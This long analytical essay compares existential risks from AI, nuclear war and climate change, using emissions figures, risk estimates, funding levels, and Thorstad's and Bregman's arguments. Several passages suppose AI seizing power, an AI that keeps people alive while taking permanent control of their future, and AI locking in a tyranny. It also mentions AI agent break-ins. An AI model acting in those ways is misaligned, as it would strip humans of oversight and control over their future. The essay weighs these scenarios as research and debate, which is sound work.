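The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that governments make their promises more credible by reporting how they use AI in nuclear operations and allowing independent audits. It adds that the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with China or Russia on nuclear weapons since New START expired. For now, the promises make governments less likely to openly give AI the power to launch nuclear weapons, but they do little about poor advice, shorter decision times or better tracking of submarines.

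### Data centres and the emissions AI could save

AI affects the climate most directly through the electricity it uses. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, or roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity. It expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030. Not all of this is for AI, since data centres also store files and run ordinary websites.

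Generating a kilowatt-hour of electricity releases about 0.45 kilograms of carbon dioxide on average worldwide. At that rate, data centres caused about 0.22 billion tonnes of emissions in 2025 and would cause 0.43 billion in 2030. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so data centres' share would rise from about 0.5% to 1.1%.

AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by much more than data centres produce. The economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated in 2025 that AI could cut emissions from electricity, food and road transport by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. For example, AI can forecast wind and sunshine, which helps grid operators use more renewable power, and it can speed up the search for better meat substitutes. If data centres emitted 0.43 billion tonnes a year, achieving about 13% of the lower estimate would offset their emissions.

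But Stern and colleagues estimate what AI could save if people used it well, and nothing ensures that they will. Grid operators have to adopt the forecasts, and shoppers have to like the substitutes. Some of the savings might also have happened without AI. Three further assumptions can turn a net saving into a net increase:

- **Growth in electricity use.** If data centres' consumption doubled every five years from 2025 to 2050, it would reach about 15,500 TWh. With today's mix of power stations, that would release 7 billion tonnes a year, more than the top of Stern's range.
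- **The source of the electricity.** If nine-tenths of that power came from sources that emit no carbon dioxide, and the rest from today's mix, the 7 billion tonnes would fall to 0.7 billion.
- **Wider economic growth.** If AI made the world economy 10% larger and emissions grew in proportion, they would rise by 4 billion tonnes a year, about as much as the middle of Stern's range. AI could also help companies find and extract more oil and gas.

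Even the larger estimated changes in emissions would have a modest effect on temperature. At UNEP's rate of 0.1°C for every five years of present emissions, cutting 4 billion tonnes a year for fifty years would prevent about 0.1°C of warming. Emitting an extra 0.43 billion tonnes a year for as long would add about 0.01°C. Neither change would come close to doubling or halving the risk that climate change destroys humanity's potential, unless the world was already very near a dangerous threshold.

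Advanced AI could have a greater effect. It might invent cheap ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air, or it might drive economic growth so fast that energy use rises many times over. Nobody yet knows which is more likely.

AI might also change climate policy by changing public opinion. In a study published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024, Kaiping Chen and colleagues had more than 3,000 people talk to GPT-3, an early language model, about climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement. People with minority opinions disliked the conversation more than others did, but their attitudes moved further towards supporting action on climate change or the movement. The researchers measured attitudes just after the chat, and in the persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026 most of the effect faded within months. A chatbot that cast doubt on climate science might move people the other way.

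### How much the indirect effects add

Ord puts the risks from nuclear war and climate change at 0.1% each. Suppose AI has already doubled both, so that each would be 0.05% without it. By the removal measure, AI then accounts for 0.05 percentage points of each, or 0.1 percentage points in total. This is a hundredth of the 10% risk that Ord thinks AI poses directly.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.074% chance that nuclear weapons would cause human extinction by 2100. If AI had doubled the risk to reach that figure, it would account for half of it, or 0.037 percentage points. That is about a tenth of the 0.38% chance they gave to extinction from AI itself.

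Replacing the doubling with a larger increase makes little difference. If AI has multiplied a risk by m, and the risk now stands at R, AI accounts for

R × (1 − 1/m)

Ord's estimates for nuclear war and climate change add up to 0.2 percentage points of risk. If they already include AI's effects, AI accounts for 0.18 of those points if it has made both risks ten times as high, and it can't account for more than the full 0.2. If Ord left AI's effects out, AI could add more than 0.2 points, but it would have to make both risks 51 times as high to add as much as its direct risk of 10%.

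Indirect effects can still determine the ranking in three situations. The table gives an example of each in percentage points, ignoring the small overlap between risks.

| Situation | AI's direct risk | AI's indirect effect | AI's total effect | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's direct risk is very low | 0.05 | +0.10 | +0.15 | 0.10 |
| Global catastrophes count | 2.13 | +2.00 | +4.13 | 4.00 |
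| AI greatly lowers nuclear risk | 0.38 | −0.53 | −0.15 | 0.07 |

The top row combines Fodor's estimate of 0.05% for AI with Ord's 0.1% each for nuclear war and climate change. AI ranks last on direct risk alone, but first if it has doubled the other two risks. Someone who doubts that AI will ever seize power could therefore still consider it the most important of the three, but only if they think it has made nuclear war or climate change much more dangerous.

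The middle row uses the superforecasters' figures for a global catastrophe by 2100, which put nuclear war ahead of AI on direct risk. AI moves slightly ahead if it has doubled the nuclear risk. If it has raised that risk by only half, 1.33 percentage points of the nuclear risk are due to AI, which brings AI's total to 3.46% and leaves it behind nuclear war. Some forecasters may already have counted a nuclear war started by AI as an AI catastrophe, in which case adding the indirect effect would count the same deaths twice. The experts' figures put AI first even without the indirect effect.

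The bottom row uses the superforecasters' figures for extinction again. It shows a case where AI prevents false alarms and helps governments make agreements, and where the nuclear risk without AI would be 0.6%, about eight times the present figure. AI would then remove more risk than it adds, and the difference would be twice the present nuclear risk. If the nuclear risk without AI were about 0.45%, AI's harm and benefit would cancel out, and nuclear war would rank above AI.

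By Ord's estimates, AI would have to reduce the risk from nuclear war and climate change by 10 percentage points to offset its direct risk. The research on early warning and emissions does not suggest a benefit that large. Someone who accepts an estimate close to Ord's for AI can therefore rank the three causes without knowing whether AI makes nuclear war or climate change more or less likely.

### How war and climate stress could change AI

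Nuclear danger's effect on AI risk may matter more than AI's effect on nuclear risk, because most estimates put AI risk higher, so there is more of it to change. Suppose one percentage point of Ord's 10% estimate for AI exists because the fear of nuclear war makes governments hurry and keep their work secret. That point is five times what AI would add by doubling the risks from both nuclear war and climate change. Including its direct risk, nuclear war would then account for about 1.1 points, still far less than AI.

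Fear of war could also change who builds AI and what they build it to do. A government that expected a war might take over the leading companies, stop outside researchers from testing their systems, and train AI to obey military orders without question. Such AI might be easier for its commanders to control, but it would also be more useful to a general planning a coup. If the government instead feared that an AI race would end in an attack on its data centres, it might agree to slow down and accept inspections.

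Climate change would probably act more slowly. Heatwaves strain electricity grids, and many data centres need water for cooling, so companies might move them to cooler places with reliable power. The governments of those places would then have more say over AI. Repeated disasters could also take money and attention away from AI safety, or bring to power authoritarian leaders who wanted AI for surveillance.

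A small effect of this kind could outweigh climate change's direct risk. In the earlier example, good decisions about AI lead to a future worth 90 units and bad ones to a future worth 55. If climate stress lowered the chance of the better future by one percentage point, the expected loss would be 0.35 units. A 0.1% chance that climate change destroys a future worth 80 units is an expected loss of 0.08 units, less than a quarter as much. Nobody has measured whether climate stress changes decisions about AI by even one percentage point, and governments might also learn to cooperate after disasters. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests.

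## Whether greater influence means higher priority

The cause that most influences humanity's future can still be a poor use of the next million dollars. Other people may already be funding the best work on it, or nobody may know how to change its course.

Effective altruists usually compare causes by scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how little the problem receives already, which matters because the same sum is a larger percentage of a small budget. Together they give

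good per extra dollar = scale × tractability / current spending

In the invented example below, each 1% increase in spending removes 0.1% of the risk from either danger.

| | Danger A | Danger B |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 2% | 0.4% |
| Current spending per year | $1 billion | $50 million |
| An extra $10 million, as an increase in spending | 1% | 20% |
| Share of the risk removed | 0.1% | 2% |
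| Fall in risk | 0.002 points | 0.008 points |

Danger A is five times as large as danger B, but an extra $10 million spent on B lowers total risk four times as much as the same amount spent on A. That advantage would disappear if spending on B turned out to be only a quarter as effective as assumed, or once other donors had raised B's budget to about $200 million.

### What people spend on each danger

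Work on climate change receives by far the most money. In *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025*, the research group Climate Policy Initiative counted about $1.9 trillion of spending on cleaner energy, transport and adaptation in 2023. Much of that was ordinary investment by companies and households. Donations are easier to compare across causes. The ClimateWorks Foundation estimates that donors gave roughly $9 billion to $16 billion to limit warming in 2023.

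Private donors gave about $47 million a year for nuclear security work, according to *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022). Climate donations were at least 190 times as large. The US government spends $63.4 billion a year on nuclear matters, but much of that pays for weapons. Whether nuclear risk is neglected therefore depends on whether one thinks the weapons prevent war.

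The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, supplied about $15 million of the $47 million, or roughly a third, though Ord puts its share at 45%. It spent $100 million between 2015 and 2020, then made $30 million in final grants and left the field in 2023. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, which explains the evaluation behind that decision, reports that the groups it funded had kept diplomatic channels open and contributed to small reductions in nuclear material. But the evaluators saw no "line-of-sight" to the foundation's goals of a stronger system of nuclear agreements by 2025 and a treaty on weapons material by 2030.

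This was a judgement about tractability, made as the danger was growing. A donor could reasonably judge differently, because successful prevention is often invisible. The median nuclear expert's forecast implies about a 0.25% chance each year of a nuclear catastrophe that kills at least ten million people. If spending $15 million a year cut that chance by a hundredth, to 0.2475%, it would save at least 250 lives a year in expectation, at a cost of up to $60,000 each. If it cut the chance by only a thousandth, the cost would be up to $600,000 each.

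Toma expected a new programme at Longview Philanthropy to replace most of the lost money and leave a gap of about $5 million a year. Longview has since joined other donors in a common fund. In January 2026 the fund awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects, chosen from nearly 500 applications, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). The number of applications suggests that money is scarce, but it doesn't show how many of the rejected projects would have reduced the risk.

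AI safety has no comparable public total, partly because AI companies employ many of the researchers and rarely report what they spend on them. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important dangers from AI, far fewer than on climate change. It ranks AI as the most pressing problem because of its scale and urgency as well as its neglect.

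If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on superhuman AI, adds that money spent on work that increases a risk matters too. Its page *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?* points out that investors put tens of billions of dollars into making AI more capable, while nobody invests on that scale in creating deadlier viruses. The contrast with nuclear war and climate change is less sharp, since governments pay for new nuclear weapons and energy companies pay for new oil fields.

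### How values change the order

The same forecasts can put different causes first, depending on whose lives count and how many people a catastrophe short of extinction would kill. If extinction would kill 8 billion people and any lesser catastrophe 800 million, the superforecasters' median forecasts from the 2022 tournament imply about 44 million expected deaths this century from AI and 37 million from nuclear war. If each lesser catastrophe would kill 2 billion people instead, the figures are 65 million for AI and 84 million for nuclear war.

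Someone who counts only deaths this century could therefore put either cause first. But on these figures, someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live will care mostly about extinction and put AI first.

Climate change ranks higher for people who give more weight to near-certain harm. Suppose warming kills 300,000 people a year until 2100, or about 22 million in total. That is half of the first expected toll for AI. A person who gives speculative deaths half the weight of near-certain ones would rank the two causes about equal, with nuclear war slightly behind. The usual argument for such a discount is that estimates of speculative harm are often wrong and hard to correct. But they can be too low as well as too high, so unreliability alone doesn't show which way to adjust them.

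Justice is a different kind of reason for giving a problem priority. Countries that grew rich by burning coal and oil have harmed people on low-lying islands who emitted very little, and many philosophers think the rich countries owe them help even if the money could prevent more harm elsewhere. Similarly, a driver who injures a pedestrian still owes that person compensation after giving to a more efficient charity. The United States has obligations of this kind to the people of the Marshall Islands, where it tested 67 nuclear bombs and where people now also face rising seas. No one can yet be owed compensation for a future AI catastrophe, although people harmed by today's AI systems may have a claim.

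### Thorstad on high risk in every century

People who think humanity is in great danger usually conclude that reducing the danger is enormously important. Thorstad, who also thinks Ord's estimates are too high, argues in *High risk, low reward* that this doesn't follow, because if every century is as dangerous as this one, humanity probably won't last long even if it survives this century.

In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

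v(1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999. If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged, they gain f times the value of one century, whatever the level of risk. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century, and so is halving a 2% risk, because the first cut is ten times as likely to save humanity but the future it saves is worth a tenth as much.

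Growth in value helps only a little. If each century's value is proportional to the square of its number, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century gains 4.5 times the present century's value. Without growth, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century gains only five-ninths of a century's value.

The gain becomes very large only if the danger soon passes, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. The table shows how the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, measured in present centuries, depends on how long the danger lasts.

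| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 0.1% per century | Later risk of 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, the person should put a lot of effort into surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die and would do better to enjoy the time left.

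Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so soon. Ord and Carl Sagan hope that humanity will become wiser, but he finds no detailed account of how wisdom would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds. If the whole world acted as one country, for example, it would protect at most about twenty times as many people as a large country does now, so its reasons to reduce the risk would be at most about twenty times as strong.

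Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they do on clean air. Thorstad replies that in Aschenbrenner's model, danger comes from consumption, whereas most of the risk people fear comes from new technology. Safety research can also create danger. For example, a country that learned to steer asteroids away from the Earth could also steer one towards it.

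Thorstad's argument applies to every existential risk, so it doesn't by itself move climate change or nuclear war above AI. It weakens the case that preventing extinction matters more than preventing deaths now. Someone who accepts it has more reason to rank the causes by expected deaths this century, which can put nuclear war first, or to give money to people in poverty instead.

### Whether advanced AI could end the dangerous period

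Thorstad sets aside one argument for the time of perils hypothesis, that advanced AI might bring existential risk under control. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to his work, takes up this argument. Nuclear war can happen in any year as long as countries have the weapons, but the danger from superhuman AI may come mainly when people first build it. If they survive that transition, a well-intentioned AI with a permanent advantage over every rival might also prevent wars and engineered pandemics.

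The reply puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. A reader asked why it was not 0.5% or 50%, and was told that the figure is a subjective judgement. Even so, a small chance of lasting safety greatly raises the value of reducing risk now. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the risk falls from 20% to 0.01% per century after this one, and a 95% chance that it stays at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about ten times as much as the present century, and a hundred times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to stay at 20%.

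Uncertainty about the level of risk has a similar effect. Nicholas Stern's review of climate policy assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which gives humanity less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for 10,000 years. If the yearly risk is instead equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%, that chance rises to about 18%.

This reply sets AI apart from the other two causes, because preventing nuclear war or limiting warming would not also protect people from engineered pandemics. But an AI powerful enough to stop every war could also keep its owner in office. Its arrival could therefore end the dangerous period but lock in a tyranny, so the reply depends on who controls the AI as well as on whether people survive its arrival.

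It also means that delay carries risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that postponing superhuman AI gives researchers more time to make it safe but exposes humanity to other dangers for longer. On Ord's figures, existential risk from everything except AI is 8.7% per century, or about 0.9% per decade. If superhuman AI would eliminate those other risks, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the AI risk by more than about 0.9 percentage points, from 10% to roughly 9%. Engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers account for most of those 0.9 points, while nuclear war and climate change account for only about 0.02.

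### The objection to ranking dangers at all

Some researchers reject ranking separate dangers. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the study of existential risk concentrates on individual hazards and pays too little attention to what makes societies vulnerable to them. They also object that a small group has built contested values into the field, such as a particular vision of humanity's technological future, while most of those affected have had no say.

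Work on interacting crises supports part of this objection. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) describes how crises in several global systems can become entangled and do more harm together than they would separately. Toma reports an example from Carl Robichaud, who helps lead Longview's nuclear programme: after a nuclear war, frightened governments might expand surveillance, rely on AI they cannot safely control, or turn to biological weapons. If both the war and the AI were necessary for a permanent loss, a ranking would count that loss under each.

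A foundation with a limited budget can rank projects instead of hazards, crediting each project with everything it does. The usual argument for ranking hazards is that a foundation with $10 million has to give it to someone, and if it refuses to compare causes, it will choose by habit and personal contacts. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody should compare, but comparing projects is enough to avoid choosing that way.

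For example, a store of food and seeds could help people survive both a nuclear winter and a global harvest failure. Ord puts the risks from nuclear war and climate change at 0.1% each. If the store removed 5% of both, it would lower total risk by 0.01 percentage points. An AI project would achieve the same reduction by removing a thousandth of the risk from AI, which he puts at 10%. A broad project can therefore reduce total risk as much as one aimed at a much larger danger, but only if it removes a much larger share of the risks it affects.

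Cremer and Kemp's complaint about values is harder to answer with a budget. In the calculation of deaths above, changing the number of people a lesser catastrophe would kill reversed the ranking of AI and nuclear war, and giving future people a different weight could reverse it again. A foundation can at least publish the weights it uses, so that the people affected can dispute them.

### Whether concern about AI distracts from other harms

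Some critics say that talk of extinction from AI distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. *Big bang, low bar* quotes critics in the *Washington Post* who made the broader complaint that people worried about AI obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others".

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) divides the distraction argument into four claims. According to this argument, talk of extinction attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't yet exist.

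They find little evidence that it does these things. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. In 2024 California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so he is not neutral. The paper concedes some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased material from training data may help with today's harms but do nothing about a loss of control.

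In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about its immediate harms, and a third read about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in a single style so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

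Reading about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On the same measure, their concern about immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

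One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance when adjusted for the number of tests. The third experiment was larger and found no such drop, so the result may have been due to chance.

These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget the harms AI does today. But they measured opinions immediately after one exposure, not how governments divide their time or foundations divide their money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The most obvious possible example of money moving away from work on another danger is MacArthur's departure from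 the nuclear field, but the foundation attributed that to a lack of progress towards its goals, not to greater concern about AI.

### Bregman and the critics of extinction talk

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman thinks paying too little attention to AI is the greater mistake. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2026), he compares people on the political left who dismiss AI with people on the right who denied climate change. Climate deniers first said the planet was not warming, then that humans were not responsible, and later that action would cost too much. He argues that AI sceptics have retreated in the same way. They said that AI could only imitate, then that it could not reason, that businesses would not use it, and that the industry was a financial bubble.

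Bregman's main evidence is a series of measurements by the testing organisation METR. In 2022, AI could complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person about 30 seconds. By early 2026, it could complete tasks that would take 12 hours. This is strong evidence against the prediction that AI would stop improving, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous the improvement is. No theory connects the length of a programming task to the chance of a catastrophe in the way that well-tested physics connects carbon dioxide in the air to warming.

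Swoboda and colleagues quote a 2024 interview in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She doubted that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, and thought the focus on extinction drew attention away from more important problems. METR's measurements don't refute her view, because a system can work alone for 12 hours and still act in line with human values. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are more relevant evidence against it.

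Blake Richards and colleagues gave another reason in 2023 to doubt that AI would cause extinction. They argued that a superintelligent AI would depend on people for energy, chips and repairs, so it would have reason to preserve them until machines could run the whole economy. In their view, people would have many chances to intervene before then. This is a stronger argument against extinction than against existential catastrophe in general, because an AI that kept people alive to run its power stations could still take permanent control of their future.

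Bregman says little about machines killing everyone. He worries more about terrorists using chatbots to make biological weapons, attacks on power grids and, above all, the concentration of power. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and had to give them rights in return. If machines do the work and fight the wars, he argues, their owners may no longer need anyone's consent. Many critics of warnings about extinction share his concern about the power of technology companies, so they could support some of the same laws without agreeing on the chance of extinction.

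Bregman nevertheless rejects a moratorium on AI, because companies would move their data centres from California to Texas and then to Abu Dhabi. He proposes government institutes that test AI, international agreements, and many more data centres in democracies. The last two proposals are in tension, since a country that is building as fast as it can has less reason to accept a limit. His precedent for an agreement is the arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which worked by limiting what each side could build.
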